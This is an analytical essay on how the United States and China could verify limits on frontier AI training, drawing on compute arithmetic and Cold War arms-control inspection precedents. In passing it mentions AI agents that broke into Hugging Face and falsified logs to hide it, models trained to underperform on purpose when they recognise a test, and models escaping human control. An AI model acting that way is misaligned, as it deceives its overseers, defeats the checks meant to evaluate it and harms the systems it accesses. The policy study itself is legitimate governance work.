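# Verifying limits on frontier AI development between the United States and China

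## What there is to verify in frontier AI development

Frontier AI development is the work of building the most capable AI models, and a small number of companies in the United States and China do most of it. Researchers and some politicians fear that very capable models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control, so they have proposed limits ranging from a duty to report accidents to a complete halt. If the two countries agreed on any such limit, each would want a way to check that the other was complying. The official AI talks they agreed to hold in September 2026 have no mechanism for verification or enforcement (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026).

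Verification matters partly because American officials doubt that China would match a US pause. Asked in 2025 whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats his answer as a clear example of the problem. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a moratorium on the same ground in September 2026, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). There is less evidence of a similar concern in Beijing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese government backed away from stricter safety proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. This suggests a similar concern, but it is a second-hand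 account of a policy debate rather than an official statement.

Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides might prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does worst if it holds back alone, so neither holds back without information about what the other is doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that reliable checking can make a deal possible in such cases. This works only if both sides would prefer restraint.

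Some argue that the United States could restrain its own AI development without waiting for a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work so closely. On that reasoning, slowing American development would also slow Chinese development, so the United States could regulate by itself. The argument seems strongest for a modest slowdown. A lead of some months is too short to sustain a limit meant to last for years, and relying on it gives China no assurance about what American companies are doing.

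Verification is the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. It consists of gathering evidence, which is called monitoring, then weighing that evidence and reaching a finding. For example, metering a data center's power use is monitoring, and deciding that the readings do not match the owner's account is a later stage of verification. The host is the country whose facilities another party checks, and the inspector is the country or body that checks them. Under a reciprocal agreement, the United States and China would each be both host and inspector.

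A state can do some monitoring of another country's AI development without permission, using its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence sources. Arms-control specialists call these national technical means. Harack and colleagues expect them to reveal the broad features of a country's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power plants, but not what its computers are calculating. An inspector needs the host's cooperation to learn that.

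### Chips, training and compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training means making or improving a model. The developer's computers run the model on data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

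Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. A developer connects thousands of these chips for a frontier model in a data center, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast links between chips. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

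The same chips can train a new model one week and run an existing one for customers the next, and a satellite photograph of the building will not show which they are doing.

### Rules that might be checked

Inspectors can check an aim such as "keep AI under human control" only after someone turns it into a claim that evidence could show to be true or false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, European and Chinese authors, makes this step one of its main subjects. The rules under discussion differ a good deal in how much an inspector would have to see.

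The least demanding rule is a duty to tell the other government about serious AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. To verify such a rule fully, an inspector would need to see companies' internal logs and know when officials learned of each incident. Neither government is likely to allow that, so each would probably judge the other by incidents that crossed the border or became public. Even the logs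 might mislead, since nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Reuters reporting that VOA cites.

Advance declaration of large training runs goes further. The host announces that a company is about to train a model above a certain size, and Baker and colleagues describe two separate jobs for the inspector. The first is to confirm that the declared computing was what the host claimed. This requires evidence from inside the data center about how many chips there were, how they were linked, how busy they were and what they were running. The second is to confirm that nobody carried out an undeclared large run, in either a known data center or a hidden one. This requires an inventory of the country's chips and some way to look for chips not listed in it.

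Verifying a rule that requires tests before release involves more direct scrutiny of the model. Baker and colleagues give the example of a test that measures how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the result indicates an unmanageable risk, the developer must address it before deploying the model widely. The inspector would need to observe the test or see a trustworthy record of it. The inspector would also need proof that the released model is the one that was tested and that wide release did not begin early. Otherwise, a developer could submit a less dangerous version for testing, or train a model to do badly on purpose when it recognizes a test.

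A cap on training compute forbids runs above a threshold. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats runs over such a threshold and unauthorized data centers as the two violations that an inspector must be able to detect. Compute measurements have to be more accurate than under a declaration rule, because a company that wants the strongest legal model will train up to the limit. The inspector also has to add up the compute from every part of a run, since a developer might divide it among several sites or firms, or stop just below the cap and resume training months later under another name.

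The strictest limit is a halt to training, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organization, favors. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), verifying a limit or a halt would require governments to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the models trained on them can do. Under a halt, inspectors would not have to sort legal large training runs from illegal ones, because all of them would be breaches. But data centers would presumably keep serving existing models, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference on the same machines. Missing a violation would also matter more, because a hidden project gains more when everyone else has stopped training.

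Most of this verification is not yet possible. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### The example rule

The running example is a rule that each side must declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP in advance and let the other side monitor it. The rule adapts the reference case that Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, set out in *Proving the Negative* in August 2026. Daley (2026) gives no number for the threshold, so 10^26 is only illustrative.

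The rule lets a company train as large a model as it can afford, provided that its government declares the run and the other government can monitor it. This gives both sides warning. In Daley's version, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrow reports drawn from those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host cover equipment or restrict measurements while still answering the inspector's question. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

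Daley assumes that both governments care more about avoiding surprise than about surprising each other, and he concedes that a country that expects a durable, decisive lead would have little reason to join an agreement. He does not consider other countries, although a working agreement would need the cooperation of every state that hosts large numbers of the relevant chips.

Whether a run crosses the threshold is a matter of multiplication:

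total FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of running

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so they run well below their theoretical peak. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^19. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, three and a half times the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. With 10,000 chips, the developer would need about 290 days to reach the threshold.

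| Chips in the run | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2,900 (nearly eight years) |
| 10,000 | about 290 |
| 100,000 | about 29 |

The rule would not affect university groups and small firms, because training a model on a thousand of these chips would take eight years, longer than anyone would wait. Faster chips would change the figures in the table. If each chip does five times as much useful work, a fifth as many can finish in the same time, so the two governments would have to revise any rule written as a number of chips rather than a number of operations.

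Of the three inputs, the rate of useful work is the hardest for an inspector to establish, because it depends on the program and on the skill of the engineers. An inspector with access to the building can count the chips, and can time a run from power readings or logs. If a host reports half the true rate, the calculated total is also halved, so a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP appears to be 0.9 × 10^26, which is under the threshold. Baker and colleagues list estimating this rate, and the power use that should go with it, among the unsolved research problems.

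### Why training compute is the usual object of monitoring

A developer needs three main inputs to make a model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and carry across a border on a small device. Chips are physical objects, which Harack and colleagues think makes them easier to control. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that compute is traceable and quantifiable and comes from a highly concentrated supply chain, so there are few places where new chips can enter circulation unrecorded.

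Large training runs are also physically hard to hide. Thousands of chips working together need a great deal of electricity, cooling and networking for a long time. Baker and colleagues define the large-scale use they want to oversee as thousands of chips over multiple months. Daley stresses that a large run can produce evidence while it is still going on, before there is a finished model to deploy or copy.

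Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse compare compute with uranium but also show where the comparison fails. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium, which distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material. Computations leave no physical trace, so an inspector who visits a data center the day after a forbidden run will find the same racks as the day before. Inspectors can see the buildings fairly easily but not how they are used, which is why many proposals rely on records or devices that capture the work as it happens.

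Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, because better algorithms or more inference compute can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

### Three tests of an acceptable mechanism

A method of checking any of these rules has to pass three tests before both governments could be expected to agree to it.

Verification must detect serious cheating. Missing a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would hardly matter under the example rule, but missing one ten times the threshold might matter a lot. Detection must also come early. Daley observes that an inspector who learns of a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning.

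Verification must protect the host's secrets. According to Daley, the evidence needed to determine whether a training run crossed the threshold could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Scholars in China share this concern. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets.

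An agreement must set the same threshold and rights of access for both countries, and neither should be able to alter or switch off the monitoring equipment alone. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the full designs of such equipment so every party can examine them, and requiring several parties to approve any update. Baker and colleagues identify untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for checks built into chips. Beijing would have good reason to refuse a monitoring feature that an American company had designed and only Washington could change, and Washington would refuse a Chinese equivalent.

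## How arms-control agreements have been checked

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades working out how to check each other's nuclear forces, and most proposals for AI verification borrow from the methods they developed. China was not a party to any of their missile treaties, but both China and the United States belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept some inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

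### Three inspections or seven

The National Security Archive counts 231 nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. World opinion helped push the three countries into talks on a ban. Other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere or the ocean from outside Soviet borders. Underground tests were harder to verify because seismographs, which record the shock of an explosion, could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, as Daley recounts. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported that the US government believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests smaller than five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case.

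The dispute then turned to how many inspections to allow. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and accused the West of wanting only to send "NATO spies" into the country. It had some grounds for suspicion, since it had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in May 1960.

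In January 1963, the two governments released letters in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, again accepted two or three inspections a year. An American official called this inadequate but hopeful, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Bends on Nuclear Inspections*, a modern retelling of 1960s news. The United States lowered its demand to ten inspections and then, in February, to seven, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

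Neither number has an obvious scientific basis. In an Eisenhower-era document published by the nonprofit ICAAD, American negotiators rejected any quota based on a "purely political decision" and insisted on scientific facts and detection capabilities. A few years later the American figure had fallen from 20 to seven. Better seismology may explain part of the fall, but the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Daley reads both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

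A simple calculation supports him. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs detected 70 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union in a year and that one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them about a 4 percent chance of reaching the right one, and seven would give them 10 percent. Real inspectors would not choose at random, so their success would depend far more on how well they could narrow the list than on the number of visits. Daley notes that, besides the number of inspections, the two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

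In July 1963 the American negotiator Averell Harriman reported from Moscow that Khrushchev was ready to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water without the non-aggression pact he had also wanted, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The treaty the governments signed the next month left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors to check. Both superpowers continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

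The United States and China might likewise agree to limit only what a satellite can see, such as the building of very large data centers, and leave out the training inside them.

### Satellites and the duty not to hide

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited nuclear missiles, they chose limits on things they could count from outside each other's territory. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, describes intensive research into ways to verify compliance without access to the other side's territory. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, one on missile defenses and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

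The Interim Agreement, whose text is in NTI's *SALT I*, limited launchers rather than warheads. Neither side could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972, and the ceiling on submarine launchers was 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. A satellite can photograph a land-based launcher because it is a large, fixed silo, but it cannot count the warheads on the missile inside.

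Each side promised to use its national technical means of monitoring in keeping with international law and not to interfere with the other side's. Each also promised not to impede this monitoring through deliberate concealment. The concealment ban had a gap, because it did not require either country to change its existing construction practices. The American delegation stated for the record that it was important to apply the ban to submarines at their berths or being fitted out. The two governments set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to handle doubtful cases.

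Reliance on satellites shaped what the agreement could cover. The negotiators could not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so they limited increases in silo dimensions to 10 or 15 percent. The United States had wanted an explicit ban on mobile land-based launchers, which are much harder to count from above, but it withdrew the proposal so the two sides could conclude the agreement.

Large data centers are the AI counterpart of missile silos. Each government could declare its sites, let the other watch them by satellite, and promise not to bury them or disguise their power lines and cooling equipment. This would be cheap, and neither side would have to admit inspectors. But unlike a missile silo, a data center has several possible uses, and they look alike from space.

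The promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring would also be less useful in an AI agreement. Satellites observe from overhead without touching anything, but Baker and colleagues also list human, cyber and signals intelligence among the national activities that could help verify an AI agreement, and these are the ones that might reveal what a cluster is computing. It is hard to imagine either government promising not to interfere with foreign hackers in its leading laboratories.

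### Declarations and factory gates

On-site inspection of nuclear missiles became possible when the Soviet Union changed its position. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, it agreed in principle to intrusive inspection, according to a negotiating history hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987 and banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Harack and colleagues give part of the credit to new methods of verifying missiles, which widened the set of deals politicians could consider.

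Verification began with an exchange of data, in which each side listed its missiles, its launchers and their locations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that inspectors made baseline visits in 1988 to check these lists, and that each side could then make short-notice inspections at sites named in the treaty, up to 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the five after that. This allowed each side up to 185 inspections over 13 years. Inspectors also watched the other side destroy its missiles and visited bases to confirm that it had closed them.

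Inspectors also lived at the factory gates. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to monitor the Hercules plant, which had made the American Pershing II missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. They examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk, a Soviet city then closed to foreigners. The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked similar, so the Americans could not treat every long object as a violation. Checking only long vehicles kept the work manageable and spared the hosts a search of everything else that left the plant.

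Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years, though the treaty stayed in force. When the United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, it no longer had the right under the treaty to send inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal. An AI agreement with inspection rights that expire would be weak against a government willing to wait until inspections ended.

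Much of this has a fairly direct AI counterpart. Each government could declare its large data centers and the number of chips in each, and inspectors could make baseline visits to count them. Monitors at the gates of chip factories could record new chips as they left, but chips would be harder to track than missiles because a chip fits in a bag, while a missile stage needs a long truck. The monitors would also have to work in third countries, especially Taiwan, where most of the leading chips are made. Gate monitors at a data center could see hardware come and go, but they could not see a finished model leave, because it is a file that can be sent over a cable.

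### Counting rules and the end of New START

A limit on missiles is harder to check than a total ban. Under a ban, finding one missile proves a violation, but under a limit, inspectors also have to know whether that missile puts the total over the limit. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 dealt with part of this problem through counting rules. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, regardless of how many it actually carried. They could then calculate most of each side's warhead total by counting its missiles.

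The parties could adopt a similar convention for the example rule by assigning a rate of useful work to each type of chip, such as the 4 × 10^14 operations per second used earlier, so that inspectors would not have to estimate it. At that rate, about 29,000 linked chips reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The rule could then count any cluster of that size as a large training run once it had operated for 100 days, and inspectors would need to know only how many chips it had and how long it had operated.

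The drawback is that the rule would also cover clusters doing other work. A company that used 29,000 chips to answer customers' questions would have to declare a training run that never happened or accept closer inspection to prove that there was no run. The number would go out of date too, because engineers can get more useful work from the same chip by rewriting the software, whereas a missile type keeps roughly the same capacity for years.

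New START, which entered into force in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of using an assigned figure, but it still counted each bomber as one warhead. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data every six months, gave each missile and bomber an identifying number, and notified each other when they moved them. The treaty dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates.

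Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then picked a missile to examine. The host opened it with covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Because the host did not know which missile they would pick, it risked being caught if it gave a false figure for any of them. Inspectors could check declared training runs the same way, by picking a few from a list and asking for evidence only on those.

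Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which Washington and Moscow had already used. It was the last treaty that let American and Russian inspectors examine each other's strategic nuclear forces. An American team preparing to inspect Chinese data centers would have to learn from people who last inspected Russian strategic forces in 2020 or earlier.

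New START also shows that a right to inspect is of little use if the host stops cooperating. When Russia kept inspectors out, the United States could protest and stop sharing its own data, but it could not force Russia to open its bases. It had to go back to using satellites and other intelligence to learn what was happening inside them.

The bargain behind these treaties may not work for AI either. Daley points out that some of them depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, which a government hoping for a decisive lead in AI would not accept.

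### Accounting for material

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors work somewhat like auditors. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. The inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, measure a sample of the material, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. At the end of each period they calculate:

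material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The nuclear material measured at a plant rarely matches its records exactly, because no one can measure powders and liquids perfectly. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for one bomb. At a plant that processes 800 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent equals that amount. Material accounting therefore works well at small plants but leaves real doubt at large ones, where inspectors depend more on seals and cameras.

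An inventory of AI chips would use the same formula. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and track chips to verify the limit. Chips are easier to count than plutonium solution because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, but there are a great many of them. Suppose a country begins the year with 2 million chips, adds 500,000 and scraps 100,000. It should then have 2.4 million. If inspectors find 2.37 million, the gap is only 1.25 percent, but the missing 30,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

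Such a gap could have innocent causes. Private companies own most of the chips, and they resell some, return faulty ones and leave others in warehouses. Nuclear operators are licensed and expect audits, but cloud companies would have to build this kind of bookkeeping from scratch.

The formula used to account for nuclear material does not work for AI models. Removing a gram of plutonium from a store reduces the stock by a gram, but a developer can copy a model's weights any number of times and the original file stays where it was, so nothing would be missing from the account.

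Accounting also covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement. A state that accepts it must also report such things as its uranium mines, nuclear fuel research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The host may still use managed access to protect commercial and other secrets.

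For AI, the wider declaration might cover chip factories, makers of high-speed networking equipment and large new power connections. An unexplained power connection would give inspectors a reason to ask for a visit. It is less clear what they could find there, because a finished calculation leaves no residue for them to swab.

The United States and China have limited experience hosting IAEA inspections. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, they voluntarily offer civilian facilities for safeguards and exclude their weapons programs. Neither has had to account to the IAEA for all its nuclear material. A complete chip inventory would be closer to that kind of full accounting.

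### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably the closest precedent for data centers, because it covers factories that could make either pesticides or nerve agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it with around 100 inspectors, according to the American Chemical Society. In routine inspections, they visit the plants and stockpiles that members have declared. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies stresses may be declared or undeclared.

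*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a treaty annex posted on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out how one state can have a suspected site in another inspected. The accusing state sends a request that names the site and explains the suspicion. The OPCW's director-general picks a team with no nationals of either state and gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The host may dispute the site's boundary, but it must bring the team to a boundary within 36 hours of the landing and let it inside within 108. A host that gets the minimum notice and uses every deadline therefore has five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry.

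Once inspectors are inside, the host may manage their access. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, and limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. It may also restrict chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals, so that it does not reveal the plant's other products. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud.

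Some of this would work for AI. An instrument could report only whether a training run passed 10^26 FLOP, much as a chemical test can report only whether a forbidden substance is present. But the annex also lets the host cover computers and log them off, which protects business data that inspectors at a chemical plant do not need. Inspectors at a data center would need to examine the computers themselves, so a host with the same right could block the inspection without breaking any rule.

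The five days are a bigger difficulty. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take wipes and soil samples, and residues are hard to remove completely. But the operator of a data center could, within hours, stop a training run, move the model elsewhere, delete the logs and return the machines to customer work. Watching the exits would not help much, since the annex exempts people and private cars leaving the site, and a drive holding a model fits in a pocket. A challenge inspection would probably be useful only if trustworthy devices or records had captured the work before the inspectors arrived.

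Private ownership adds a legal step. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department asks the owner of a private plant to consent to an inspection. If the owner does not consent within four hours, the department intends to seek a warrant. American cloud companies would presumably expect at least as much protection, so the US government would need new domestic law before it could promise access to their buildings.

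Governments have been reluctant to use challenge inspections, the strongest power in the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but no one knows how a determined host would behave. An AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections would therefore depend on a procedure that states have rehearsed but not used.

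### Who can stop an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out, although it has not entered into force. Its text (CTBTO, 2023) sets up a worldwide network of seismic and other stations. Host countries own and operate the stations, a technical secretariat supervises them, and all members can see the data. The AI counterpart might be power meters or network sensors that the host owns but cannot secretly alter. However, a seismic station can detect an explosion in another country, while a meter in a declared data center provides no information about undeclared ones.

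When data from the stations are inconclusive, a member may request an on-site inspection. The request must be based on data from the network, on the member's own lawfully used national technical means, or on both. The main difference from the chemical convention is how members authorize the inspection. Under Article IX of the chemical convention, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, three quarters of the Executive Council must vote against an inspection to stop it. The council has 41 members, according to the think tank FDD (2024), so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

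| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes required | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Result if too few members vote | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection takes place |

The two thresholds are almost the same number of votes, but one is for approving an inspection and the other is for blocking it. A country accused of making chemical weapons has half a day to find 31 governments that will vote to block the visit because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, neither can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members do not vote to block it. A host therefore has to assume that inspectors could arrive at any site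 within days, and it needs plans to protect secrets even at places that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

Under the test-ban treaty, the accuser needs enough votes in favor of an inspection, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. If both countries sit on the council, 21 of the other 49 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining. A powerful host has four days to lobby them, and it could probably find 21 governments that would rather not take sides. This leaves the host much less exposed, but more doubtful cases go unexamined. The burden shifts back to the host once inspectors are in the country, because after their first progress report the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

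The chemical weapons rule would give more assurance for AI, since a delay of a few days may be enough to remove the evidence. But it would also expose more, because a right to inspect any location would extend to military and intelligence data centers. A rival could use requests to learn which sites the host most wanted to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this by letting its council review each request for abuse and consider whether a country that misused the right should bear some of the cost.

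A treaty between only the United States and China would have no neutral majority to settle disputes over inspections. If a joint commission had to approve each inspection, the host could veto all of them. Requiring both governments to agree before an inspection was canceled would instead let the accuser insist on every one. The INF Treaty avoided votes by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year to use as it chose at listed sites. A similar quota would limit how often each country had to open its data centers, but the two governments would have to agree on the number, which Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to do in their talks on a nuclear test ban.

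## What the United States has accepted and refused

No public document from the US-China AI dialogue sets out what monitoring of American AI companies the United States would allow. The main evidence is its past conduct: the inspectors it has admitted, a treaty it turned down, and the exceptions Congress wrote into law. Officials' statements about AI are weaker evidence because a president can change position more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

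The missile treaties are the best evidence that the United States might let Chinese inspectors in. It let Soviet inspectors live beside a private company's rocket plant in Utah, and later let Russian inspectors count warheads at its bases. In each case, American inspectors got the same access in return, and the visiting inspectors had only narrow questions to answer. Where the United States expected to learn less from the other side, it was much more protective.

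### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no verification measures. Its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it in 1995, according to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. By 2001 the chairman of the talks had a 218-page compromise text. On July 25 that year, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support it, even with changes. His speech is in Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

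Mahley argued first that the protocol would not catch cheats, and contrasted it with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only a limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are recognizable by the equipment they need to handle toxic and corrosive materials. Inspectors can visit all of them, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and said they changed often, so inspectors would have visited a random sample from a list that was itself almost random. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information.

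Mahley also argued that the United States had more to lose than anyone else, because it had the most extensive biodefense program that any participant had described. If countries had to declare only a few sites, a cheat could work at the others, but declaring every site would expose American defenses. Company secrets were also at risk, because a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how it produces cheaply. Mahley thought inspectors might infer such things whatever the company covered up. Covering things up might also attract false accusations, which the company could refute only with some harm to its business or to national security.

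Negotiators also disagreed about export controls. Mahley quoted a demand from the talks that members dissolve their parallel export-control regimes once the protocol was in force, and objected that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty."

Washington rejected both the draft and further efforts to negotiate such an agreement, according to *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001), and the talks collapsed. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

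The detection argument applies only partly to AI. The clusters that could cross the example rule's threshold within a few months are few and recognizable, like chemical plants. Mahley's objection would apply to a rule with a much lower threshold, because thousands of ordinary data centers could cross it.

His arguments about secrets apply almost unchanged to AI, because a count of a company's chips reveals its capacity much as the size of a plant does. The dispute over export controls would probably return too, since China has reason to ask for better access to American chips as part of any deal.

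### Exceptions in American law

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Congress limited inspectors' powers in the 1998 law implementing it. Under the US Code's *National security exception* (2019), the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the country after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. A president who used the exception to stop a challenge inspection would be doing alone what the convention requires 31 members of its Executive Council to agree on.

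The US Code's *Title 22* contains several further limits on chemical inspections:

- No one may send a sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.
- Inspections do not extend to financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it.
- An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons.
- The president may object to an individual inspector as a risk to national security or "economic well-being," and no court may review the objection.
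- Employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not accompany the inspectors.

The sample rule, if applied to a data center, would require copies of training logs to stay in the United States, and any recorded work would have to be re-run there to check it. The exclusion of research data would matter more, because the records of a frontier training run are research data. An agreement would therefore have to name each kind of record that inspectors could see.

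Congress was stricter still with the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which the United States was not obliged to accept. The US Code's *Title 22* bars the government from declaring or opening to the IAEA any current or former Defense or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance." The United States alone decides what this exclusion covers. Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, told senators that the exclusion allowed the United States to deny inspectors access "anytime, anyplace," according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*.

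Congress conceded little on environmental sampling. Under the US Code, the president may allow it only after reporting to Congress that it would not expose anything of direct national security significance, and that it is necessary to help the IAEA detect secret nuclear work in a state without nuclear weapons. Setting a good example does not satisfy the second condition.

The United States gave up little by accepting inspections with these exceptions, because nobody needed the IAEA to find out whether it had nuclear weapons. Susan Burk, a State Department official, defended the inspections for their "political purpose," according to the Arms Control Association. Under an AI agreement, China would depend on inspections of American sites and would claim every American exception for itself. If both countries excluded their defense sites, either could do an undeclared training run at a military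 cluster. American negotiators would probably ask for similar exceptions first, but if they badly wanted access to Chinese data centers, they might end up accepting terms closer to those of the missile treaties.

### Voluntary oversight at home

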